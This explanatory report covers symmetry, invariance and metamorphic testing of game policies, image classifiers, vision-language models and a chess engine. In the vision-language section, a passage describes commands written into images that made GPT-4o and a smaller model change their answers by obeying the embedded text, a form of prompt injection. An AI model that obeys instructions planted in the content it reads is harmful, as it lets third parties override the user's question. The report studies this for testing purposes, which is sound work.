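# Using symmetry and invariance transformations to test whether a policy has learned a concept

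## What the test is and the terms it uses

Symmetry testing checks whether a system has learned an abstract concept or merely something that tends to accompany it. The tester alters an input without changing the concept, then checks whether the system's output stays the same or changes to match the alteration. For example, a program that has learned "wide at the bottom, pointed at the top" instead of what a triangle is will not recognise a triangle turned upside down. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Psychologists ran them on children much earlier, most famously in Jean Piaget's conservation tasks. The tester needs only inputs and outputs, so the method works on systems whose inner workings nobody can read.

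### One position, eight boards

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that the whole test can be done by hand. The cells are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom, so 5 is the centre and 1, 3, 7 and 9 are the corners. In this example, X holds cells 1 and 2, O holds cell 5, and it is O's turn. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), a study of small language models learning this game, counts a threat wherever a line holds two of a player's marks and one empty cell. X is therefore threatening to complete the top row, and O has to block at cell 3. Any other move lets X win on the next turn, while the block leads to a draw if both sides then play well.

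Now turn the paper round, or hold it up to a mirror. A square has eight symmetries, counting the one that does nothing. O stays in the centre throughout, and the rest goes like this:

| What happens to the board | X is on | O must play |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Quarter turn clockwise | 3 and 6 | 9 |
| Half turn | 8 and 9 | 7 |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | 4 and 7 | 1 |
| Left-right mirror | 2 and 3 | 1 |
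| Top-bottom mirror | 7 and 8 | 9 |
| Mirror in the diagonal through 1 and 9 | 1 and 4 | 7 |
| Mirror in the diagonal through 3 and 7 | 6 and 9 | 3 |

A player who understands what a threat is will block on all eight boards, but one whose only rule is "take the top right corner" will block only on the original board and the last one in the table, and will lose the other six games.

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into an action or an answer; here it turns a board into a cell number. Each row of the table applies a concept-preserving transformation, meaning a change to the input that leaves alone everything the concept depends on. Sliding O's mark from cell 5 to cell 3 would be a concept-changing transformation, because it removes the threat even though the board still has two Xs and one O. The eight boards are the orbit of the first one, which is the set of all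 inputs that the chosen transformations can produce from it. An orbit can have fewer than eight members; a lone X in the centre looks the same after every turn and every mirror, so its orbit has only one. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) applied all eight symmetries to ten tic-tac-toe boards and got 76 different boards, not 80, which is possible only if nine of the ten had full orbits and one had an orbit of four.

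Write g for a transformation and g·x for what it makes of the input x. A function f is invariant if

f(g·x) = f(x)

for every input and every transformation in the set. "Is X threatening to win?" is a question with an invariant answer, since it is yes on all eight boards. The blocking move is different, because it has a location and has to travel with the board. For a policy π and a state s (the position the player faces), the requirement is

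π(g·s) = g·π(s),

and a policy that meets it is equivariant. Turning the board and then choosing must give the same cell as choosing and then turning. For the quarter turn clockwise, the left side is the move on the turned board, cell 9. The right side starts from cell 3, the move on the original board, and a quarter turn carries cell 3 to cell 9. As van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, point out, invariance is just the special case of equivariance in which the matching change to the output is no change at all.

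### The game has to be symmetric too

The test works only if the transformation preserves the rules of the game. Suppose only horizontal lines counted as wins. A left-right mirror would still preserve the rules, but a quarter turn would move X's two marks from a row into a column, where they would no longer threaten a win. A player would then be right not to block.

Van der Pol and colleagues put the condition in terms of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards. For every state s, action a and transformation g,

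R(s, a) = R(g·s, g·a)

T(s′ | s, a) = T(g·s′ | g·s, g·a)

where R is the reward for taking the action and T is the probability that the next state is s′. In words: the transformed action in the transformed state earns the same reward and leads, with the same probability, to the transformed outcome. Their example is a pole hinged on a cart. If the pole is falling to the right, the cart must move one way to catch it, and if the whole scene is mirrored it must move the other way by the same amount.

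Finding the right g can take care. In *SWAP*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built left-right symmetry into the controller of a four-legged robot. To mirror the robot's situation, they swapped the readings of the left and right legs and flipped the sign of its sideways velocity, but left its forward velocity unchanged. A tester who gets one of those signs wrong will mistake their own error for a fault in the robot.

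Mirroring a chess position left to right moves the king's home square from the e-file to the d-file, where the ordinary rules do not allow castling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a mirror test for language models that evaluate chess positions, and 349 of its 500 pairs lost castling rights in the mirror. The two positions in such a pair have different legal moves, so strictly speaking they are different problems. The experimenters kept a pair only if Stockfish, a strong chess engine, rated its two positions within 80 centipawns (0.8 of a pawn) of each other, which makes the pairs roughly equivalent. That seems a reasonable fix, but a small disagreement between a model's evaluations of the two positions means very little.

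### When several moves are equally good

If the condition holds, the value of a position, meaning the result when both sides play as well as possible, must be invariant. In tic-tac-toe, this can be shown by working backwards from the end of the game. A finished board with three Xs in a line still has three Xs in a line after it is rotated. For a board one move from the end, the boards that can follow its rotated version are exactly the rotated versions of the boards that can follow the original, so the best available result is the same. The same argument applies to each earlier move, back to the empty board.

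Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, prove the general version for a single agent. The optimal value function V\* is the only solution of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Transforming V\* by a symmetry g gives a function that also solves the equation, so the two functions must be the same and V\*(g·s) = V\*(s). The same argument applies to the value of each action. Therefore, if A\*(s) is the set of best actions in s, then A\*(g·s) = g·A\*(s).

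A player that picks a single move from that set cannot always be equivariant. Suppose X opens in the centre. O's four corner replies all hold the draw, and the four edge replies all lose. Every symmetry leaves this board unchanged, so g·s = s, and equivariance would require O's move to satisfy π(s) = g·π(s) for all eight transformations. The only cell that no rotation moves is the centre, which X occupies. So a flawless player that picks one definite reply breaks equivariance whichever reply it picks. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives the general principle that the output of an equivariant function must have at least as much symmetry as its input. Here, one marked corner has less symmetry than a board with a lone X in the centre.

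*Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states without qualification that the optimal policy satisfies π\*(g·s) = g·π\*(s). This holds when there is one best action, or when the policy is random and spreads its probability evenly over the tied best actions (a quarter for each corner, in the example). Zhen and colleagues correctly prove the random version. Their proof for policies that pick a single action takes the first of the best actions in some fixed ordering, and it assumes that the symmetry preserves the ordering. A quarter turn moves each of the four corners to the next, so it cannot preserve any ordering of them.

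Ties also cause problems on asymmetric boards. A player with two equally good moves may choose one on the original board and the other on the rotated board without misunderstanding the position. A tester can avoid this by using only positions with one best move, like the one in the table, or can compare the moves' values and accept any tied move.

### Testing without an answer key

A tester can look up the right move in tic-tac-toe, but most systems worth testing have no such reference. Software engineers call a source of correct answers a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of testing a program without one the oracle problem.

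Suppose a tester wants to check a program that computes sines to 100 digits, but doesn't know the correct digits of sin(1.234). Because sin(π − x) = sin x, the tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, turned this trick into a general method and named it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a big network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest, but it is easy to swap the start and the destination and check that the distance stays the same. They note that the route itself may differ. The distance corresponds to the value in the tic-tac-toe example, and the route to the move.

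Another of their examples, a program that solves a system of linear equations, involves both kinds of relation. Swapping two of the equations must leave the solution unchanged, which is invariance. Swapping two of the unknowns must swap the corresponding entries of the solution, which is equivariance. Their program has a bug in one line but still solves a particular system of three equations correctly, so substituting the answer back into the equations would not reveal the bug. When the second and third equations are swapped, the program reports that there is no solution.

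The first run is the source case, and the run on the altered input is the follow-up case. The rule that connects their outputs is a metamorphic relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines such a relation as a necessary property of the intended function, which means any correct system must satisfy it. A violation therefore shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. Satisfying the relation doesn't prove that a system is correct, since many wrong systems satisfy it too. The formulas for invariance and equivariance are both metamorphic relations, but a metamorphic relation doesn't have to involve symmetry. For example, adding a price limit to a hotel search should return a subset of the earlier results.

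Applied to a concept, a complete test runs as follows.

1. Choose the relation. Name the concept, find a change that leaves it alone, and work out how the outputs must be related. For threats, the board turns and the block must turn with it. This is also the moment to check that the rules and rewards respect the change.
2. Collect source cases, preferably ones with a single right answer.
3. Apply the transformation to each of them to make the follow-up cases.
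4. Run the system on everything. If its answers vary from run to run, repeat the unchanged source cases too, because a system that disagrees with itself on identical input will look as if the transformation had confused it. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can vary even at settings that ought to make them deterministic.
5. Compare the outputs, after undoing the transformation where the relation is equivariance. Numerical outputs need a tolerance.
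6. Count the violations. The violation rate is the share of tested pairs or groups whose outputs break the relation.

The violation rate depends heavily on whether the last step counts pairs or groups, and on which pairs it counts. Say a policy blocks correctly on seven of the orbit's eight boards and fails to on the other. If the tester compares each follow-up with the source, the violation rate is one in seven, or 14%, when the failure is on a follow-up, and 100% when it is on the source. Comparing every board with every other gives 7 violations in 28 pairs, or 25%. Treating the whole orbit as one group that passes or fails together gives 100%. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing how each was counted.

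Nagar and Tan ran this test. They used reinforcement learning to train language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, to play tic-tac-toe, and kept some orbits out of the training data. On symmetry-related boards, the models chose corresponding moves 56.7% of the time for orbits they had trained on and 57.7% for orbits they had never seen. A perfect player would score 100% on positions with one best move. Weak play explains part of the gap, since even the strongest model found a best move only about three times in four. It can't explain all of it, because a bad player can still be perfectly equivariant if it makes corresponding mistakes on corresponding boards. The comparison between the two figures is probably more informative, since it shows that training on every version of a position did not make the models' moves on those versions more consistent.

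### What "having a concept" means here

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept, and a test of behaviour can't settle the question. Under the modest working definition used in this report, a system has a concept to the degree that it can track a feature of its input across changes that don't affect that feature.

The working definition includes "to the degree" because a system can cope with some changes and not others. Nagar and Tan also replaced the letters X and O with random characters, and their models' accuracy dropped only a little. When they drew the board as a grid of text characters instead of describing it in words, their best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. Neither change affects who is threatening what. By that definition, the model has some grasp of the game, which carries over to new symbols but largely not to a new layout.

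*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) likewise treats understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom of the scale. But Freeborn requires the system to have an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions, as well as the right behaviour. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) also looks inside the system. A simulated agent meets 27 objects, labelled only by number, and learns to predict the results of six experiments on them. It could do this by memorising the right answers for every object. The researchers count it as having found the concepts only if they can identify, in its internal structure, the three hidden variables that determine the results (mass, charge and size).

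In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a still more demanding standard, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, if they have the idea of being G, and that b is F, if they can think about b. Ried and colleagues cite Evans among the defenders of the view that genuine thought requires abstract concepts that combine freely with one another. Someone who has the concept of a threat can apply it to either player, on boards they have never seen, and to a threat that nobody has made yet. A program that blocks X on all eight boards but never detects when O has two in a row would do well on the working definition, at least for threats by X, but would fail Evans's constraint.

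## Image classifiers under rotation, shift and altered objects

Nobody can define a photograph of a dog the way one can define a threat in tic-tac-toe, so an image classifier has to work out a rule from labelled examples. The people who train it can't read that rule, but they do know some conditions it must satisfy. For example, if every pixel moves one place to the right, the dog is still a dog, so the label should stay the same.

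For decades, engineers expected convolutional networks to satisfy this relation without extra work. These networks slide the same small filters over every part of an image, so a filter that responds to a dog's ear should respond wherever the ear appears. Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed a forerunner of these networks around 1980, gave this as a reason for the design. Training also encourages the relation, because engineers usually show the network random crops of each photograph, which put the dog in a slightly different place each time. Training on altered copies is called data augmentation.

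### One pixel to the side

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, checked whether the relation really held. They took six networks that were standard at the time and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For each photograph they made a pair of images that differed by one pixel, in four different ways:

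- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to fit the network, and then moved the square by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels across, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They left the small photograph where it was and enlarged it by one pixel.

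People can't see the difference within any of these pairs, but the networks often classified the two images differently. One version of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed its top prediction on 14% of the cropped pairs and 29% of the black-background pairs. Another version, from a different software package, did so on 6% and 20%. The experimenters picked the change in advance and applied it to every image, rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network.

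Both kinds of pair are imperfect tests. Moving a crop drops a line of pixels at one edge and adds a new line at the other, so the two images contain slightly different information. The mirrored chess positions that lost their castling rights had a similar flaw. Placing the photograph on a black background keeps all its pixels but produces pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the failure rates are much higher on those pictures.

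### Where the invariance gets lost

When an image shifts, the output of a convolution shifts with it. Subsampling can break this pattern, because the network keeps only some of a filter's responses, such as every second one, to reduce computation.

Suppose a filter detects the dog's ear, and its responses along one row of the image are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the network subsamples by keeping only the first, third, fifth and seventh values, it loses the response to the ear. If the image moves one pixel to the left, the responses become 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the network keeps it. Many networks end by adding up the responses over all positions, which here gives 0 before the shift and 1 after it. The effect multiplies with each subsampling step. InceptionResNetV2, one of the tested networks, ends up keeping one position in 60 in each direction, so exact invariance can be expected for only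 one shift in 3,600.

Signal engineers have a standard cure, which is to blur before subsampling. Azulay and Weiss work through an example that shows why it isn't enough. Blurring the two rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 gives

0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0.

Keeping every second value leaves 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so the total no longer depends on the shift. But a neural network also has nonlinear steps, which typically suppress weak responses. If the next step removes everything below 5, the first row loses all its values and only the 6 remains in the second. When the researchers tested networks retrained with blurring, a one-pixel shift of a small embedded photograph still changed the answer about 15% of the time. A network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant and no less accurate on tiny images, but it would need far too much computing on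 full-size photographs.

Training on random crops seems to have taught the networks to ignore position only in pictures like those they had seen, where the photographer had centered the dog and filled the frame with it. When the embedded photograph was close to the network's input size, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When it was about 100 pixels across, this rose to about 30% for the more modern networks. The researchers also ranked ordinary crops by how closely they resembled images in the training set. The labels of the most typical crops hardly ever changed, while those of the least typical changed nearly 30% of the time. By the working definition of a concept, these networks could track a dog across shifts to a high degree, but only in photographs framed like the training images.

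### Do newer networks still do this?

In a later test, small shifts still affected image classifiers, but less. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test with realistic shifts, which imitate a camera turning very slightly, and included two networks trained on enormous image collections, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They also tested the networks' features, the long list of numbers a network computes for each image, because other programs often use these directly. They searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one whose features were most similar to a given image's, and checked whether a one-pixel shift changed which image matched best.

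| Network | Random one-pixel shifts that change the label | Images whose label some one-pixel shift changes | Images whose closest match some one-pixel shift changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 7% | 38% |

The paper's headline figure, that one pixel matters for about 40% of images, comes from the last column. It doesn't measure how often networks fail to recognise objects. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several probably match almost equally well, so a tiny change in the features can change which one matches best while the network still confidently labels the image a golf ball. One pixel can also change the label itself, but for a good network and a normal photograph this now happens less often than the 2018 figure of 30%.

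DINOv2 and many other recent models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches instead of sliding filters across it. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, found that random shifts changed the answer of one small transformer on 8.6% of images. They then rebuilt it so that shifts would pass through cleanly, which cut the figure to 0.5% at almost the same accuracy. Training took 487 hours instead of 69. (Networks that are equivariant by construction come up again near the end of this report.)

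Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have the same problem. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tried eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels on each image, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted images (counting by pairs), and at least one of the eight shifts changed its answer for 19% of the originals (counting by groups). For Gemini 2.0 Flash the figures were 7% and 17%. Both models are now long out of date.

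Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar numbers for a more recent but much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B. It changed its answer on 6% of shifted images, and for 17% of images at least one shift changed the answer. Answers went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times, so comparing accuracy before and after the shift would have shown almost no difference. Changes in both directions also suggest that many of these answers were close to guesses, which fits Rosenfeld and colleagues' finding that answers that stay the same under every alteration are much more likely to be correct.

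Wani and colleagues report that the larger models they tested were more accurate but no more stable, so increasing size doesn't seem to solve the problem. There is less evidence about the strongest current systems, and it concerns brightness instead of position. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that slight differences in exposure can change the final answers of frontier models too. In its illustration, the model's two replies are identical until one has "a new task" where the other has "another task", and they then gradually diverge towards different conclusions.

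A model can change its answer even when it has seen the scene correctly. Rosenfeld and colleagues also wrote short commands such as 'Answer "No"' across the images, which left the scene the same but added an instruction to the picture. On 92% of images, at least one command changed GPT-4o's answer. Wani and colleagues compared commands with other additions to the image. Commands changed 19% of their model's answers, random strings of letters 6%, and empty boxes 4%, so most of the changes caused by commands came from the model reading the text and obeying it. Rotation needs similar care. Tilting a photograph by 30 degrees shouldn't affect whether there is an elephant in the room, but it might change which ball is on the left, and so whether the ball on the left is blue.

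### Measuring equivariance inside a network

A model's answer can also stay the same while its internal features change a lot. Wani and colleagues found that writing text over an image could shift their smallest model's internal features almost as much as replacing the image with an unrelated one, even when the answer didn't change. To detect such shifts, a tester has to measure equivariance at the layers between input and answer.

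The simplest measure is the output error,

‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖,

which is the distance between the two sides of the equivariance equation for a network f. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a test in this spirit. The experimenters transformed an image, extracted DINOv2's features, undid the transformation on the features, and passed them to a simple program that labels each region of the picture. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the true regions, the score was 0.762 for untouched images and 0.760 for shifted ones. It was only 0.476 for images turned upside down and 0.456 for images turned by 90 degrees. A cow lying on its back is still a cow, so the system as a whole fails the test for large turns.

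It is harder to tell whether the features themselves are at fault. Undoing a rotation on the features assumes that they should rotate like a picture. But a network might have one feature for vertical edges and another for horizontal ones, and a quarter turn should also swap those two. No one specified how the network's hidden features should transform, so the g on the right-hand side of the formula is unknown.

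A tester can estimate how a layer's features change when the image is transformed. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015), did this by fitting maps from the features of the original images to those of the transformed ones. If a good map exists, the layer is close to equivariant. The result depends on which maps the tester allows. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, built a perfectly equivariant set of features that included squared values, which no linear map can transform correctly, so the fitted maps left large errors despite the equivariance.

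Gruver and colleagues took another route in *The Lie derivative for measuring learned equivariance* (2023). Turn the input by a small angle t, run the network, and turn the output back by t. For an equivariant network the result doesn't depend on t at all. The Lie derivative is the rate at which it starts to change as t moves away from zero:

d/dt [g_t⁻¹ · f(g_t · x)] at t = 0.

It picks up small local failures, but it still needs someone to say how the output should turn.

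Schlesinger and colleagues get round this by asking a weaker question. If a layer is equivariant, some reversible rule connects its output Y on the original image with its output Y′ on the transformed image. So each output must determine the other completely, whatever the rule is. They measure this with normalised mutual information,

NMI = 2·I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)),

where H is the information in an output, in bits, and I is the amount that the two outputs share. Any value below 1 rules out equivariance. A value of 1 doesn't prove it, because the two outputs could determine each other through a rule that has nothing to do with rotation.

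Their worked example compares two classic image filters. The Sobel-x filter subtracts the brightness on the left of a point from the brightness on the right, so it responds to vertical edges. The Laplacian compares a point with its neighbours on all four sides. With the usual weights, Sobel-x gives 8 and the Laplacian gives 2 on a three-by-three patch whose left and middle columns are dark (−1) and whose right column is bright (+1). A quarter turn makes the edge horizontal, so the left and right are equally bright and Sobel-x gives 0. The Laplacian still gives 2. After a half turn, Sobel-x gives −8.

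The researchers ran both filters on all 65,536 possible four-by-four black-and-white images, simplified the outputs a little, and got these values:

| Rotation | Sobel-x | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

After a quarter turn, Sobel-x has about a fifth of the shared information it would need, because the positions of vertical edges are a poor guide to where the horizontal ones are. A half turn only changes the sign of the output, which is perfectly reversible, so the measure is 1. A tester who assumed that the output should simply rotate with the image would have compared 8 with −8 and reported a large error.

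Mutual information is not a useful measure for real networks, because their outputs are so fine-grained that practically every image gets a different one. If no two images share an output, any pairing of outputs is reversible, even a random one, so the score is always 1. For real layers, the researchers instead use centred kernel alignment (CKA). They tabulate how similar each pair of images in a batch is according to the layer's features, do the same for the rotated batch, and compare the two tables. If rotating the images rotates or reflects all the features together, the tables match and the score is 1.

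Subsampling a feature map without blurring it first raised the true equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA barely changed, going from 0.9994 to 0.9995. This kind of subsampling is what makes convolutional networks sensitive to shifts, so a high CKA score is not good evidence that a network is stable under one-pixel shifts.

With that caveat, the method does show how augmentation affects equivariance. The team trained networks that were not equivariant by design, with and without rotated training examples, on tasks from image recognition to predicting fluid flow. Augmentation made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks. The exception was colouring in black-and-white pictures, perhaps because that depends more on texture than on position. In one comparison on point clouds, networks fell short of a perfect score by 0.042 without augmentation and 0.009 with it. An untrained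 network fell short by 0.460.

On the same four networks, a measure based on the Lie derivative gave almost the reverse ranking, with the untrained network best and a provably equivariant one worst. The untrained network scored well because its output barely changed, whatever the input. The equivariant network scored badly because its features rotated with the input, and the measure is based on the assumption that features stay fixed.

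### When the object changes and the answer doesn't

In the extreme case, a classifier gives the same answer to every image. It passes every shift and rotation test but cannot tell a cat from a dog. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this classifier in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* as their simplest illustration of excessive invariance, in which the output stays the same although the input has changed in a way that matters.

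Real networks have this fault as well. Most research on fooling classifiers looks for adversarial examples of the familiar kind, in which a change too small to see makes the network change its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described the opposite kind. Write D for the classifier and o for the oracle, in practice a person. In an invariance-based adversarial example, x becomes x\* such that

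D(x\*) = D(x) but o(x\*) ≠ o(x).

To find such images, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into as many numbers as the image contains, uses 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ignores the rest. They combined the 1,000 scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network was about as accurate as common ones of the time, and a different search method produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet.

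Some of this is unavoidable, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and any function that reduces them to 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores. Surprisingly, the images that share a set of scores look like natural pictures of different things. The researchers attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right label but not for using the rest of the image. If a patch of texture is enough to identify a dog, the network can label the image correctly without using the dog's shape.

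### How training for robustness can make it worse

The standard defence against ordinary adversarial examples is to train the network to give every image within a fixed distance of a training image the same answer as that training image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this training can increase excessive invariance.

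They argue that requiring a classifier to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original leaves room for error whatever ε is. For a handwritten 3, ε\* is the size of the smallest change that would make people read it as another digit, say a 5. Pixel distance is a crude guide to meaning, so some changes larger than ε\* still leave it a 3, such as sliding the whole digit sideways, which alters a great many pixels. If ε is at most ε\*, the slid 3 is outside the protected range and the classifier may misclassify it. If ε is larger than ε\*, the 5 is inside that range and the classifier has to call it a 3.

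A better measure of distance would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original problem. If some distance always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest. The defence treats every change smaller than ε as concept-preserving, but some of them aren't. This is the same mistake as assuming that rotating the board preserves the concept in a game where only horizontal lines count.

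To test the argument, the researchers altered 100 digits from MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten numerals. For each one, a program searched for the closest digit of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and then made the original more like it within a set limit. One kind of limit capped the number of pixels changed, which averaged about 26 of 784. The other let every pixel change, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under each kind of limit.

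Forty people labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered, to test whether the alterations had really changed the digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55% of digits when the limit was on the number of pixels changed, on 21% at a limit of 0.3, and on 37% at 0.4. Alterations made by hand at 0.4 succeeded 88% of the time.

The researchers then measured how often the classifiers matched the new human labels. On digits altered within the 0.3 limit, an undefended network matched 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never matched. On digits with few changed pixels, the undefended network matched 80% of the time and the defended ones between 27% and 58%. These samples are small because they include only the alterations that convinced people. But the researchers also trained networks with a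 range of ε values, and agreement with people fell as ε rose.

One network came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that a program altered at that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label won't change, and for many of these digits the label should have changed.

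Such a classifier can do well on ordinary tests because the test digits are centred and upright, and features that mean little in general can predict their labels quite well. The researchers' example is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and very hard to disturb with small changes. Relying on it is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers in familiar conditions without using the intended concept. Training for robustness favours such shortcuts because a crude feature is harder to disturb than the exact shape of a stroke. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

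The argument doesn't depend on any particular network, so it still applies. The percentages come from small digit classifiers, which the researchers chose because nobody had managed to train strongly robust classifiers for anything harder. But they show that photographs have the same problem with distance, since replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change an image by exactly the same distance as adding noise that nobody notices.

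### Who decides what the altered image shows?

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, wanted to train networks on the generated digits but found that the labels assigned by the program were often wrong, so they had ten people label 500 of the digits. An ordinary network retrained with the program's labels fell from 99.9% to 7.9% accuracy on normal digits, while one retrained with the human labels scored 95.0%. Since 7.9% is worse than guessing, something more than a few bad labels may have gone wrong in that run.

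The objection is a good reason not to let a program decide whether a concept has changed. It weakens the earlier result much less, because Tramèr and colleagues scored the classifiers against human labels and left out the alterations that hadn't convinced people. Rauter and colleagues found the same trade-off. Training against ordinary adversarial examples raised their network's accuracy on those examples from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds together gave 79.0% and 71.0%, which is a better balance but below the best score on each.

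A tester can look for both faults in the same way, by including changes that should alter the output. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes such a test for models that score how well a caption fits an image. Rewording the caption should leave the score about the same, while changing a single object, colour or number should lower it. A model that ignores its input would do perfectly on the reworded captions and fail on every swap. The swapped caption is a matched control, a test item that resembles the harmless one except that the relevant fact has changed. The video tasks later in this report also use matched controls.

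## A chess engine shown the same position in mirrored and rotated form

The rules of chess determine whether an altered position is equivalent to the original, so testers don't need to ask people, as they would with images for a classifier. But the best chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades, so when one rates a position as slightly better for White, no grandmaster can say with authority that it is wrong. A match shows which player is stronger, but not which individual evaluations were mistakes.

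Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such mistakes in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free, superhuman chess program. They gave it pairs of positions that must have the same value and compared its evaluations.

### What a contradiction proves

Their framework is metamorphic testing written as logic. Let P be a relation between inputs that a person can check, and let Q be a relation between answers. The two belong together if, whenever P holds of some inputs, Q must hold of the true answers, even though nobody knows what those are. A model f is consistent with P and Q if, for all inputs,

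P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For a rotated board, P is "the second board is the first one rotated" and Q is "the two values are equal". As with any metamorphic relation, a violation proves that at least one value is wrong, but not which one. It also sets a minimum size for the error. If the two values differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more.

Proving that a model never breaks such a rule is usually out of reach, but a single counterexample proves that it sometimes does. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules without exceptions, so that every violation would be a real error, and accepted that they would miss errors of other kinds. (They also applied the framework to forecasts and bail decisions by language models, which come up later.)

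### Four checks that the rules of chess justify

Leela scores a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). A neural network makes a first estimate, and a search then refines it by exploring possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in nodes, which are roughly the positions that the network evaluates along the way. The researchers used 400 nodes for most tests, which is enough for superhuman play. They checked four things:

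- Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for instance when the king is in check and has a single square to go to. Playing a forced move can't change who is winning, so the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- The evaluation should also stay about the same after the move that Leela recommends, because a position's score is supposed to assume the best play from both sides already. Some drift is legitimate here, since the end of the game is now one move closer and there is less left to be uncertain about.
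- In position mirroring, White gets Black's set-up, Black gets White's, and the turn passes to the other colour. The player to move faces exactly the same problem as before.
- Board transformations are the rotations and reflections from the tic-tac-toe example, which turn one board into as many as eight.

The full set of board rotations and reflections works only on positions without pawns or castling rights. A white pawn on e7 is one move from promoting, but a half turn of the board puts it on d2, where a white pawn starts the game. A quarter turn would require it to move sideways. Rotation also breaks castling, as the left-right mirror did. The other pieces move the same way in every direction, so a position with only those pieces can be rotated or reflected in any of the ways a square can.

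For the first three checks, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Masters rarely reach positions without pawns, so for the board transformations the researchers generated 200,000 pawnless positions by placing the same four pieces for each side at random. They compared Leela's scores across the transformed versions of each board and recorded the largest difference. The table shows how often the difference exceeded each threshold.

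| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
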